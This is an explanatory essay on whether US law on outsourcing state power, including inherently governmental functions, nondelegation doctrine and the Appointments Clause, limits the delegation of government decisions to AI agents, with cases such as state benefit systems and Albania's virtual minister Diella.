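# Which Government Decisions Should Never Be Delegated to AI Agents: What the Law on Outsourcing State Power Says

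## The question, and the two bodies of law that bear on it

Governments routinely delegate, which means giving others the authority to decide or act in their place. A legislature hands rulemaking to an agency, the agency's head hands casework to staff, and the agency pays private companies to run its call centers and computer systems. The law limits what a government may delegate and to whom. By late 2026, American agencies had begun to pilot AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on their own, for example by issuing notices, moving money or changing records. Legislators and judges wrote the existing limits for people and companies, and it is an open question whether governments can also use them to determine which decisions an AI agent should never make.

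Suppose a state puts an AI agent in charge of its food-assistance files. The agent compares one recipient's stated income with payroll data, finds a gap, and concludes that the state has paid her too much. It ends her benefit, writes and mails the notice, and files a claim against her next tax refund. No official has read the file. The payroll record may belong to someone else with the same name, but she will find that out only after the notice arrives, and then she has to persuade somebody to check. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) notes that people whom a state wrongly cuts off can go months without compensation, even if they regain eligibility.

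### What governments already run

The case is invented, but agencies already use AI for parts of it. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in tools that analyze food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. They have a financial reason to do so, because a new federal law will eventually require most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more to pay part of the cost of benefits. Michigan's department told Route Fifty that eligibility staff remain responsible for every case decision (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs has given a similar assurance about its own benefits (Robles, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, 2026).

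The Internal Revenue Service has gone further with a pilot that one of its directors, Jim Clifford, described in November 2026. Older models flag unusual tax returns, an AI agent then "builds a case" on the likely frauds, and a person makes the decision. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) raises the concern that the taxpayer may not be able to find out what the agent left out.

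Officially, a person decides in all of these programs, but staff cuts make that harder to sustain. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the people. Rojas was talking about IT work on monitored networks, and wanted agents to hold minimal privileges. He was not proposing to let them decide who gets food benefits, but staff shortages also occur outside IT departments.

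Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, made fraud findings against over 40,000 people without using an AI agent of any kind. A later review judged between 85 and 93 percent of the findings to be mistaken. The state settled the resulting lawsuit for $20 million in 2022, according to a guide by the technology vendor Tecla.

In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management and spending, published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses across 41 federal agencies, excluding the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register AI Analytics built from OMB's file, lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, with the rest under none of those headings. Because the total includes retired uses, it is slightly inaccurate to describe all 3,611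 as planned or active, as people often do. The total was still 3,611 when AI Analytics rebuilt the register on August 20, 2026.

Estimates of how fast the number is growing depend on the 2024 count used. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69 percent, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105 percent, using a lower 2024 count of 1,757. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting more than its use of AI.

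The entries range widely. In *AI Use by the US Government*, a June 2026 essay in Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier picked out several that alarmed them: a Bureau of Prisons system, still in development, to assess new inmates' potential for misconduct; a Department of Health and Human Services tool that scans grant applications for conflict with the administration's policies; and Department of Energy tests of AI that would control nuclear reactors and respond to safety incidents autonomously. The inventory also has 70 entries for translation. Most descriptions are about a sentence long, and a reader often cannot tell whether a system decides, recommends or only sorts. As Sanders and Schneier partly concede, the inventory therefore can't really support their view that it shows a massive transfer of decisions from people to machines.

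OMB defines "high-impact" uses as those in which AI serves as the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. Agencies gave that label to 445 entries, about 12 percent of the total. By AI Analytics' count, they reported an established way to appeal for only 16 of them. Agencies left the appeal question blank for 317 entries, but a blank doesn't necessarily mean there is no way to appeal, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires an answer only once a high-impact system is fully deployed. Even among deployed high-impact uses, though, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of entries lacked some required information about safeguards.

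### What makes an agent different

A fixed program applies rules written in advance. It always gives the same answer for the same income figure, and an official who doubts the answer can trace it to the rule that produced it. An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps. In the food-assistance case, it would choose which databases to search, how large a gap matters, and whether to write to the recipient before or after stopping her payments. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, describing agents as systems that plan, adapt to context and pursue goals over sequences of actions. Much government AI is neither a fixed program nor an agent. The prison tool, for instance, would assess an inmate and leave any action to someone else.

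The difference matters for delegation. When an agency installs a fixed program, it has already decided how to treat every case the rules cover, and the program carries out that decision. If it instead uses an agent to work through its files, it leaves some decisions for the agent to make later. In ordinary language that is delegation. More exactly, it is subdelegation, because the agency is passing on authority it received from a legislature. It is less clear whether a court would accept either word for something that happens inside the agency's own computers.

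### Contracting rules and nondelegation cases

Contracting rules govern what work a government may buy from outsiders. Their central category in the United States is the inherently governmental function, work so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may do it, however honest or skilled a bidder may be. Landyn Rookard, a law professor at Loyola University New Orleans, reviews the category's history in *Inherently Human Functions*. He concludes that Congress and the executive branch developed it because they feared that outsourcing would weaken the government's independence, accountability and capacity, not because the Constitution forbids delegation to private parties, as some scholars have suggested. These rules bear directly on AI when an agency buys it. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses whose inventory entries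 record who built the system, though most entries don't record this.

Nondelegation case law concerns who may hold public power at all, and judges derive it from the Constitution. The term "nondelegation" covers two distinct doctrines.

The public nondelegation doctrine limits what Congress may give to the executive branch. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the President adjust import duties to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. Today that means a general policy and some boundaries. The test is not hard to pass, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) points out that the Court has upheld even a power to set "fair and equitable" prices. Eskridge and Rao, in *Article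 I, Section 1*, disagree about whether such leniency is wise, but both accept that the Court has barely enforced the doctrine since the New Deal.

The private nondelegation doctrine forbids the government to give its power to a private party without supervision. The standard example is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the largest coal producers and the miners to negotiate wages and hours that would bind smaller producers who had not agreed to them. The Court struck the arrangement down, objecting that it let private persons regulate competitors whose interests conflicted with their own. Private parties may still help if an agency supervises them and keeps the power to decide. This condition is known as subordination, and the Court applied it again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

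The private nondelegation doctrine is less settled than that summary suggests. In *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, Volokh (2023) calls it elusive and perhaps nonexistent. Volokh thinks courts and scholars have conflated several objections: that Congress cannot give this power away, that this recipient cannot exercise it, or that something will go wrong in how the recipient applies it. Separating them is useful for AI because nobody doubts that Congress can authorize benefit decisions, and the doubt is about whether an AI agent can be the one to make them.

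Sources also disagree about whose delegations count. Brown (2016), in *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, wrote that the nondelegation doctrine reaches delegations by Congress but not subdelegations by agencies. The Congressional Research Service takes a broader view of the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a grant of power by an agency can raise the same problem as a grant by Congress. The disagreement matters because agencies will use AI agents far more often than Congress will, and on Brown's reading much of the constitutional law would not apply when they do.

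### From outsourcing to AI

The argument that connects this law to AI agents is short:

1. The law bars the state from giving certain decisions to outsiders, and does so for stated reasons.
2. Those reasons apply to AI agents at least as strongly as they apply to outsiders.
3. So the state should not give the same decisions to AI agents.

Rookard has made the fullest case for something like it, proposing that Congress and the executive branch create a category of "inherently human functions" modeled on the contracting rule. The category would be based on lasting harm to individuals that is hard to put right, and the people most affected would help fill in the details. Rookard does not adopt the contracting list itself, which agencies have struggled for decades to apply, so the proposal is more cautious than a claim that the same decisions should be off-limits to both contractors and AI.

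Most of the weight rests on the claim that the reasons carry over, and they don't all carry over equally well. Take the reason in *Carter Coal*. A coal company that writes rules for its competitors stands to profit from them. An AI agent owns no mine. (Its vendor may have interests of its own, which is a different problem and perhaps one that contracting rules can handle.)

Reasons that depend on supervision look stronger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on Australian law, warns that agents act too fast and in too great a volume for any accountable official to review each act. It says there is a real constitutional question about whether a government may delegate core functions on those terms. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to central banks and regulators works because those who delegate can monitor the body, assess its performance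 and take the power back. If the delegate is vastly more capable than they are, it understands them better than they understand it, and the monitoring fails. Better AI would ease concerns about mistakes, but it makes this problem worse.

Refusing to delegate decisions to AI can also harm the public. Engin and colleagues want to keep some decisions for humans, but they also hold that a government fails the public when it declines a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. Sanders and Schneier say that even the programs that alarmed them could be run responsibly. AI agents also have to be compared with real caseworkers, who misread files too.

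Five criteria recur in the law on outsourcing, and all five turn up in the food-assistance case. Discretion is the authority to choose between lawful options when no rule dictates the choice, as when the agent treats a gap in the data as grounds to stop payment at once. The case involves the power to bind third parties because the decision changes the recipient's rights without her consent. Final approval concerns whether an official with the time, knowledge and authority to say no must agree before the decision takes effect. Accountability requires an identifiable person who must give reasons and whom others can correct, remove or hold liable. Coercion is the state's power to use or threaten force, to detain and to punish. Taking a tax refund is a milder measure that may or may not count as coercion.

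Even if every criterion pointed the same way, showing that present law bars an AI agent from making a decision would not show that an AI agent should never make it. Present law changes quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, included provisions on when people could appeal an automated benefit determination to a human reviewer. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. If Rookard is right about the history of the contracting rule, that rule is also a policy choice, which Congress could reverse by statute. Conversely, a decision may be legal to automate today and still be one that no government should automate.

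It is also harder to show that a decision should never be delegated than to show that it should not be delegated yet. A high error rate is a good reason to keep an agent from handling benefit files this year, but that reason no longer holds if the agent's error rate falls below the caseworkers'. Engin and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty with what they call the Non-Delegable Core. They leave open how good machine judgment may become, and argue that any decision exercising governing authority needs a structure in which a human remains answerable for it, however good the output.

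## What American contracting rules reserve for government employees

Federal contracting rules already prohibit agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental functions," which is roughly equivalent to a ban on delegating certain decisions to AI agents. The main statutory definition of these functions comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998.

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as work "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees. The Act required agencies to publish lists of the commercial work they still did themselves, and protecting inherently governmental work was not its main aim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), the bill began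 as the Freedom from Government Competition Act, and Congress defined inherently governmental functions to contrast them with the commercial work on those lists.

The Act then describes what the definition covers: work that requires discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government, including judgments about money and entitlements. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), the part of OMB that sets policy on government buying, adopted this definition in Policy Letter 11-01, its guidance to agencies on what they may contract out. The letter places five kinds of act under it:

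1. binding the United States to do something or to refrain from it, by contract, regulation, order or other means;
2. determining, protecting and advancing the country's interests, for example through military action, diplomacy, litigation or the management of contracts;
3. significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons;
4. appointing, directing or controlling federal officers and employees;
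5. exercising ultimate control over federal property, including the collection and spending of federal money.

The definition normally excludes gathering information for officials or advising them, as well as work that is "primarily ministerial and internal in nature", such as mail rooms and cafeterias. A task is ministerial if fixed rules and known facts determine its correct result. The word "internal" makes this second exclusion considerably narrower. Calculating a pension from a formula may be ministerial, but the result goes to someone outside the agency, so the exclusion does not clearly cover it.

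The five acts are too broad to apply mechanically. A guard who moves prisoners between jails affects their liberty, yet the same policy letter leaves prisoner transport open to contractors.

### How the definition reached its present form

In 1992, before the FAIR Act, Policy Letter 92-1 used almost the same wording. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying, gained a subpart on inherently governmental functions in 1996. In 2003 OMB replaced Policy Letter 92-1 with a revised Circular A-76, which governs competitions between agency staff and companies for commercial work. The revised circular reserved only "substantial" discretion for government employees. It also omitted the appointment and direction of federal employees, which the FAIR Act includes.

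Agencies therefore had several similar definitions with different explanations, and in 2008 Congress told OMB to produce a single one. In March 2009 President Obama also warned that the line between inherently governmental work and work that could be contracted out had blurred, and that contractors might already be doing inherently governmental work. OMB published a draft letter in 2010. More than 30,350 people and organizations commented, all but about 110 of them by form letter, and OMB settled on the FAIR Act's definition.

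That did not quite produce a single definition. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service found that the FAR still used wording close to the circular's and included a statement that the definition is "a policy determination, not a legal determination."

### Four tiers of work

Policy Letter 11-01 sorts work into tiers, with different conditions for using contractors in each.

| Tier | Who may do the work | Example |
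|---|---|---|
| Inherently governmental | Federal employees only | Awarding a contract |
| Closely associated | Employees or contractors, but the agency must first give special consideration to its own staff and must supervise contractors closely | Drafting the technical evaluation of a bid |
| Critical | Employees or contractors, if the agency keeps enough expertise to stay in control of its mission | Mediation for the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service |
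| Other | Employees or contractors | Putting the evaluation in the contract file |

Closely associated functions worry the government because a contractor who prepares a decision can end up making it. About 30,000 of the commenters signed a form letter asking the Office of Federal Procurement Policy to reserve these functions, and critical functions too, for federal employees. The office refused because a ban would keep agencies from using outside expertise. Instead, it gave agencies a checklist. They must set a range of acceptable decisions in the contract, assign enough qualified staff to oversee the work, and address conflicts of interest. They must also identify contractors and their products wherever the public might mistake them for officials or official documents. Agencies could apply this last requirement almost unchanged to letters written by an AI agent.

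Critical functions raise a different worry, that an agency will come to depend on its contractors. An agency that has lost the people who understand a task can't judge a contractor's work or carry on if the contractor defaults. The office declined to list critical functions because they vary between agencies and over time. The tiers overlap, since a task can be both critical and closely associated.

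The letter also tells agencies to sort activities, meaning the separate tasks within a function, because one function may contain work from several tiers. In source selection, the process of choosing the winning bidder, only federal employees may decide that a price is reasonable, vote on the source selection board or award the contract. A contractor may draft the technical evaluation and the memorandum on price negotiations, provided that officials have the time and knowledge to judge the drafts independently. Anyone may file the papers. If the agency labeled the whole function commercial, a company could choose the winner, while labeling it all inherently governmental would rule out useful help from contractors.

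The FAR differs slightly from the letter on source *evaluation* boards, which assess the bids. Its list of closely associated work includes voting on such a board, whereas the letter would let contractors serve only as nonvoting members.

Agencies are now considering AI for the drafting side of this process. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) describes tools that could compare bids with the stated requirements, summarize technical approaches and flag inconsistencies. No federal acquisition rule yet governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). An older FAR rule that bears on the question, quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation, lets the deciding official use analyses that others prepared but requires the final choice to be the official's own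 "independent judgment".

A pending lawsuit may test how much that protects bidders. Smalley (2026), in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, describes a contractor's claim that the Army based a $450 million award on "a classic AI hallucination". The claim is so far unproven, and Smalley works for a company that sells AI to the military. If the claim is true, an error in work that agencies may delegate determined a decision that the rules reserve for government employees.

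### The list in the FAR

For everyday use, Subpart 7.5 of the FAR provides a non-exhaustive list of 20 functions that agencies must treat as inherently governmental.

Five of the entries concern force, justice and foreign affairs: conducting criminal investigations, controlling prosecutions and adjudicating cases, commanding military forces, directing intelligence operations, and conducting foreign relations. Four concern policy. Officials must determine agency policy, including how regulations apply, set program priorities and budget strategy, and draft testimony to Congress and replies to auditors. Three cover the government's workforce, including interviewing applicants and directing staff.

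Another five deal with property and money. Officials decide what the government buys and sells, award and terminate contracts, and judge whether a contractor's costs are allowable. They also control Treasury accounts, administer public trusts, and collect and pay out taxes, fines and other public funds.

The remaining three come closest to what people fear from AI agents, because they involve decisions about particular people or businesses. They are approving licenses and inspections, approving responses to Freedom of Information Act requests, and holding hearings on matters such as a person's security clearance or eligibility for a government program. The entry on hearings does not mention the earlier decision, made on paper, to grant or stop a benefit. To reserve that decision for government employees, an agency would have to rely on the general definition, which refers to entitlements.

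Several entries have exceptions. A contractor may handle a routine records release if statute, regulation or agency policy leaves no judgment to make. It may collect fees from visitors to national parks or mess halls when the amount is predetermined or easy to calculate, and it may examine routine invoices. It may also sell government property or buy supplies at prices within a range the agency has set. In each case the government has already made the important choice, and the contractor does arithmetic or bargains within limits. A fixed program fits these exceptions easily, but an AI agent fits them only if the agency has actually set the formula or range before the agent starts work.

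Some exceptions don't follow this pattern. The list lets outsiders arbitrate disputes, although arbitrators plainly exercise judgment, and private firms may collect some debts owed to the government simply because a statute authorizes it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and hears protests over contracts, has applied these distinctions to tasks much like those in the invented food-assistance case. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO has classified identifying overcharges and sending notices of them as commercial work. It has classified requesting a set-off against a transportation carrier as inherently governmental. A set-off recovers the debt from money the government owes the carrier. By analogy, the food-assistance agent could find the overpayment and mail the notice, but an official would have to file the claim against the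 tax refund.

The analogy is loose. The FAR binds federal agencies, but a state runs the program in the example. The carrier cases also involve nothing equivalent to ending a recipient's benefit, the step that hurts her most. And GAO usually looks at how closely the agency supervises the contractor in practice, rather than classifying functions in the abstract. When it reviewed seven functions in one set of audit contracts, it found that two were inherently governmental, two were commercial, and three were not clearly either.

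### The written determination

An agency must apply these rules before it invites bids. When staff send the contracting officer a description of the services they want, the agency head or a designated official must include a written determination that none of the functions is inherently governmental. The official must emphasize how far the arrangement would restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the government officials who use the contractor's work. The agency must resolve any internal disagreement about the determination before it issues the solicitation.

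For service contracts above a set value, Policy Letter 11-01 calls for a fuller analysis. The official checks the work against the list, the tests and any relevant statute, and considers whether the contractor's role would be so extensive that senior managers could no longer choose a different course. If the work is critical or closely associated with inherently governmental functions, the analysis should show that the agency has enough capable staff to stay in control.

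The agency's duty continues after it awards a contract. If the contractor begins to take on reserved work, the agency must regain control through closer oversight or, if that fails, bring the work back in-house.

These requirements apply to contracts for services. An agency that builds an AI agent with its own engineers doesn't sign such a contract, and an agency that licenses one may be able to argue that it is buying a software product. Nobody would then have to write the determination, even if the agent did work that the agency could never give to a contractor's employee.

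### What the FAR overhaul kept and cut

In 2025 the Trump administration began what it calls the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul to shorten and simplify the regulation. The FAR Council, the group of agencies responsible for the text, first issued model wording that agencies could adopt as temporary deviations from the FAR. Nearly all agencies did, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

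The August 2025 wording did not change the core of subpart 7.5. *Part 7—Acquisition Planning*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions by the law firm Schwabe, shows that the new version keeps all 20 functions and their exceptions, the list of closely associated work, and the written determination. Most of the edits replace "shall" with "must" or shorten a phrase. Some of the drafting looks hasty, since the new version places legal advice, the construction of buildings secure against eavesdropping, and the guarding of prisoners under the heading "contract management support".

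The larger cut was subpart 7.3, which contained the rules for competitions under Circular A-76. PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026), a summary of the Council's later proposed rule, attributes the removal to a congressional moratorium that has blocked new competitions since 2008. If so, the Council mostly removed rules that agencies could not use.

The Council also left an old difference between the FAR and Policy Letter 11-01, which has its own list of inherently governmental functions, with 24 entries. The policy letter added combat, some security work connected with combat, and the selection of grant recipients. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy undertook to work on matching changes to the FAR, but the FAR's August 2025 list still contains none of the three. Hiring a company to fight would conflict with the policy letter, and very probably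 with the FAR's general definition, but the only related entry on the FAR's list is the command of military forces.

On June 23, 2026, the Council proposed permanent rules that would move the material on inherently governmental functions from Part 7, on planning, to Part 37, on service contracts, which it called "a logical home for this service-specific requirement." The move would tie the rule still more closely to services, and an agency that licenses an AI agent might deny that it is buying a service. The comment period closed on July 23. OMB (2026) described the June package as the first of three releases, and the second followed in September (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). The Council does not appear to have issued a final rule as of late 2026, so most agencies still use the temporary deviations.

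### Is the definition circular, and does anyone enforce it?

The FAIR Act's definition is nearly circular. It reserves for federal employees any work so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must do it. The only independent criterion is a close relation to the public interest, and plenty of work that companies do without controversy, such as making vaccines, meets it.

The term "inherently governmental" is loose enough that its application can change with the administration. In December 2000 President Clinton issued an executive order designating air traffic services as inherently governmental, and in June 2002 President George W. Bush removed the designation, though the work had hardly changed in those 18 months. Congress has also applied the label in ways that are hard to predict. The Congressional Research Service lists statutes that give it to the operation of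 hydroelectric plants at Army Corps of Engineers projects and to the instructors at a federal law enforcement training center. Neither follows easily from the definition, and it seems more likely that Congress wanted to protect particular jobs.

The best defense of the definition is that agencies seldom have to rely on it alone. If a statute or the list names a function, the agency may not consider contracting it out. Otherwise, Policy Letter 11-01 provides two tests, one for work that exercises the sovereign powers of the United States and one for discretion that commits the government to a course of action. Such tests can produce an answer. GAO applied a similar discretion test when it allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to pay a contractor to write, administer and grade licensing exams for reactor operators, because the commission's detailed guidelines left the contractor no real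 discretion and commission staff would decide who received a license.

The defense works well for listed functions and less well for new ones. The people who chose the entries on the list had no better definition to work from, and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy conceded that its sovereign-powers test may be of limited value. An agency considering a kind of delegation that nobody had in mind in 1996 or 2011 can look for similar functions on the list, but the list doesn't include the reasons they were chosen.

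The policy letter's reasons are more useful here than its definition. It says it aims to ensure that government action results from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials", who answer to the President and must obey the laws on federal employees' conduct. It also warns that contractors may have motives other than the public interest and may not be subject to the controls that apply to employees. Although the warning about motives depends on what contractors are like, the aim of independent official judgment counts against letting anything, including a machine, displace an official's judgment.

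The office also rejected a "principal-agent" test, proposed by a few commenters, that would have reserved any function that would be seriously risky to outsource because the government could not control the work well enough. It replied that the test would identify much the same functions as the existing ones and might cause confusion. That may well be right for contractors, but the test might matter more for AI agents because the degree of control depends heavily on the particular system. The test could produce different results for two agents doing the same job, and the results could change each time the technology improved. It would therefore be a poor basis for a permanent ban, but it may be a good way to decide which functions to withhold from AI agents for now.

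The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. Policy Letter 11-01 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, and Circular A-76 has a similar disclaimer. The FAR is generally binding, but agencies may deviate from it under certain conditions. In some cases courts have held that plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge alleged violations of the circular, and in others they have deferred to the executive branch's own classification of functions. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if a court declared a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch would not necessarily have to stop contracting it out. GAO hears protests, but its decisions do not bind agencies.

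Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the officials who write the determinations and to OMB, which may review and change an agency's classification. President Obama's concern in 2009 that contractors were already doing reserved work suggests that this internal enforcement had not been very reliable. The lists and tests help officials who want to follow the rule, but a person whose benefit a contractor has wrongly stopped would have to base a challenge on other law, such as the Constitution or the statute that created the benefit.

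## Is an AI agent a tool, a contractor or an official?

The contracting rules restrict what work agencies may give to contractors, but an AI agent may not count as a contractor. American law has no category designed for AI agents, so a government lawyer has to fit them into an existing one. An agent could plausibly be classed as a tool, a contractor or an official, and the choice largely determines which limits apply.

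If an AI agent is a tool, like a spreadsheet, its output is the act of the official who uses it. Nobody has delegated anything, so the law on outsourcing does not apply. If the agent is part of a service that a company supplies, the company is a contractor, and the agency may not buy inherently governmental work from it. If the agent is something like an official, someone must lawfully appoint it before it can hold public power.

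### The agent as a contractor's service

Subpart 7.5 of the FAR applies to contracts for services, which clearly include some purchases of AI. For example, a company that agrees to process benefit files and uses an AI agent to do it has sold a service. If the agency could not accept a decision from the company's clerk, it could not accept that decision from the company's software either.

Licenses are harder, because an agency that runs a licensed model on its own servers can argue that it bought a product rather than a service. But another FAR provision weakens that argument. In the 2025 wording that Schwabe reproduces, it requires agency heads to ensure that no purchase request or contract "would result in the performance of an inherently governmental function by a contractor". The provision does not mention services, and the part of the FAR that contains it also covers supplies. An agency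 could reply that the provision refers to subpart 7.5 and therefore goes no further than that subpart.

Even if the duty extends to licenses, it applies only when the function is performed "by a contractor". A vendor that hosts the model on its own computers and maintains the agent is arguably performing the function, but one that delivered a model file two years ago probably isn't. Whether the duty applies to the same model making the same decisions could therefore depend on whose servers it runs on, even though someone who loses her benefit is affected the same way in either case.

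### Is the vendor the real delegate?

One way around this is to consider the company behind the software instead. The vendor trains the model, chooses which uses to permit, and can change the model's behavior with an update. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes how much power that can give the vendor. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to let the Department of Defense use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain" risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. But the government gave agencies six months to phase out the company's products, and it later softened its position to permit continued federal use.

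Agencies could not easily have stopped using Claude at once, because it runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that they depend on. Programmers also use it to write software, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which code it wrote. Goodwin and Salem conclude that a single company can destabilize some of the government's most critical functions. They also argue that policy increasingly depends on how agencies buy and configure AI, and that the public has far less say in procurement than in rulemaking.

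Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, explain the same dependence through principal-agent theory, the study of what goes wrong when one party acts for another. The standard theory assumes that whoever delegates can dictate the terms. With AI, vendors set many of the terms, and an agency that has let its human experts go may be unable to take the work back. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, people's trust in institutions and sense of control both fell sharply when a description of government AI emphasized risks of this kind. The experiment measured public attitudes, so it doesn't show how often agencies are actually unable to take work back.

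It would be a stretch to call the vendor the decision-maker in each case. In the Anthropic dispute, the company had the power to refuse a use, but it was not choosing targets. In the food-assistance example, the vendor has never heard of the recipient. Its influence is large but general, more like that of a school that trained every caseworker in the agency and can retrain them all overnight.

Policy Letter 11-01's category of critical functions, which is meant to keep expertise in-house, fits the problem better than its ban on outsourcing inherently governmental work. With a similar aim, Goodwin and Salem propose as a long-term remedy that career civil servants design and develop the AI tools the government needs. The contracting rules would then no longer apply to those tools, because there would be no contractor.

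### Agents that the government builds itself

The FAIR Act's phrase about performance by federal employees seems to close this gap. An AI agent is not an employee, because the main civil service statute describes an employee as an "individual" appointed to the civil service. Read literally, then, the definition excludes both government-built and purchased agents.

The definition is weaker evidence than it seems. Congress wrote it to choose between civil servants and companies, and almost certainly did not consider a machine that could do the work of either. Employees also use machines, and someone who calculates a pension with a computer is still the person performing the function. Applying the definition therefore depends on whether the agent is merely the employee's tool. The definition also has no legal force of its own here, because the rules that rely on it concern only lists of commercial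 work and contracts.

The wording is better evidence of purpose. Congress defined the category by who must do the work, though it could have defined it as work that companies must not do. Together with the policy letter's aim that officials exercise independent judgment, this gives some support for extending the rule to in-house agents, but Congress or OMB would have to make that change.

### Could a government appoint an AI agent?

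The third possibility is to treat the agent as an official. Under the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, the President nominates the most senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, the courts or department heads appoint "inferior" officers without Senate confirmation.

The US Department of Justice's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) defines a federal office as a continuing position to which the law delegates part of the government's sovereign power. *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), also from the department, applies the test to individuals, who need an appointment only if they hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority. The Supreme Court has treated rulemaking, enforcement and some kinds of adjudication as significant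 authority.

On any ordinary reading of the law, an AI agent could not be a federal officer, even if it ran a federal licensing program for years and did everything an officer does. The Justice Department's tests for who is an officer refer to an "individual" and a "person". The Constitution requires officers to swear an oath and allows Congress to impeach them. An AI agent can produce the words of an oath, but nobody could hold it to them. The Appointments Clause is also partly a means of controlling officials, and that control requires someone who can respond to it.

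The natural conclusion seems to be that significant authority must stay with an appointed officer, and that an AI agent may act only when its acts are legally that officer's own. A government lawyer might argue instead that, because the wording requires only individuals to be appointed, an agent can exercise such authority without an appointment. That argument is untested, and it would have the strange result that Congress could give an unappointed program a power it could not give an unappointed clerk.

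The Appointments Clause does not cover most federal caseworkers, who are employees rather than officers. It also does not govern state agencies, which run food assistance.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come close to making an AI system an official, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a "virtual minister" that was to handle public tenders. Presidential decrees on the new government made Rama responsible for Diella. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant provisions, arguing that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the Constitution or existing law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

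On October 8, 2026, a majority of the court rejected the request, so the decrees remain in force. The court held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, so its ruling did not accept a machine as a minister. Its announcement is published in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The court considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied. The provisions were not general rules, because their legal effect fell on the prime minister individually. The lawmakers could not raise a dispute between branches of government, because they were not a party to one. The court could not examine a minister's eligibility, because there was no actual officeholder.

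The court published its reasons on November 9. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the majority described Diella as an AI program without legal capacity, which officials use as an instrument to process data in public procurement. Diella is also not a ministry, because it has no organization, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

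Legally, Diella is therefore software with a minister's title, which the two dissenters would have removed. The ruling is clear that the title carries no power, but this offers less protection than it seems to. Because Diella is not a minister, the rules on who may become a minister and what other positions a minister may hold do not apply to it. If procurement officials award tenders as Diella recommends, it could have as much influence as a minister without any legal authority.

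The majority's reasoning also relies entirely on the view that an AI system is a tool. If it can only be a tool, every lawful decision it produces has to be the act of some official, and it isn't clear that courts will always treat these decisions as an official's acts.

### Can a machine's act be a minister's act?

In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) accept that algorithmic systems are technically tools, but argue that in practice these systems govern when they allocate benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk. Governing, in their view, requires lawful authorization. British law has a well-developed way of attributing one actor's decision to another, and it provides a test of whether a machine's decision can count as an official's.

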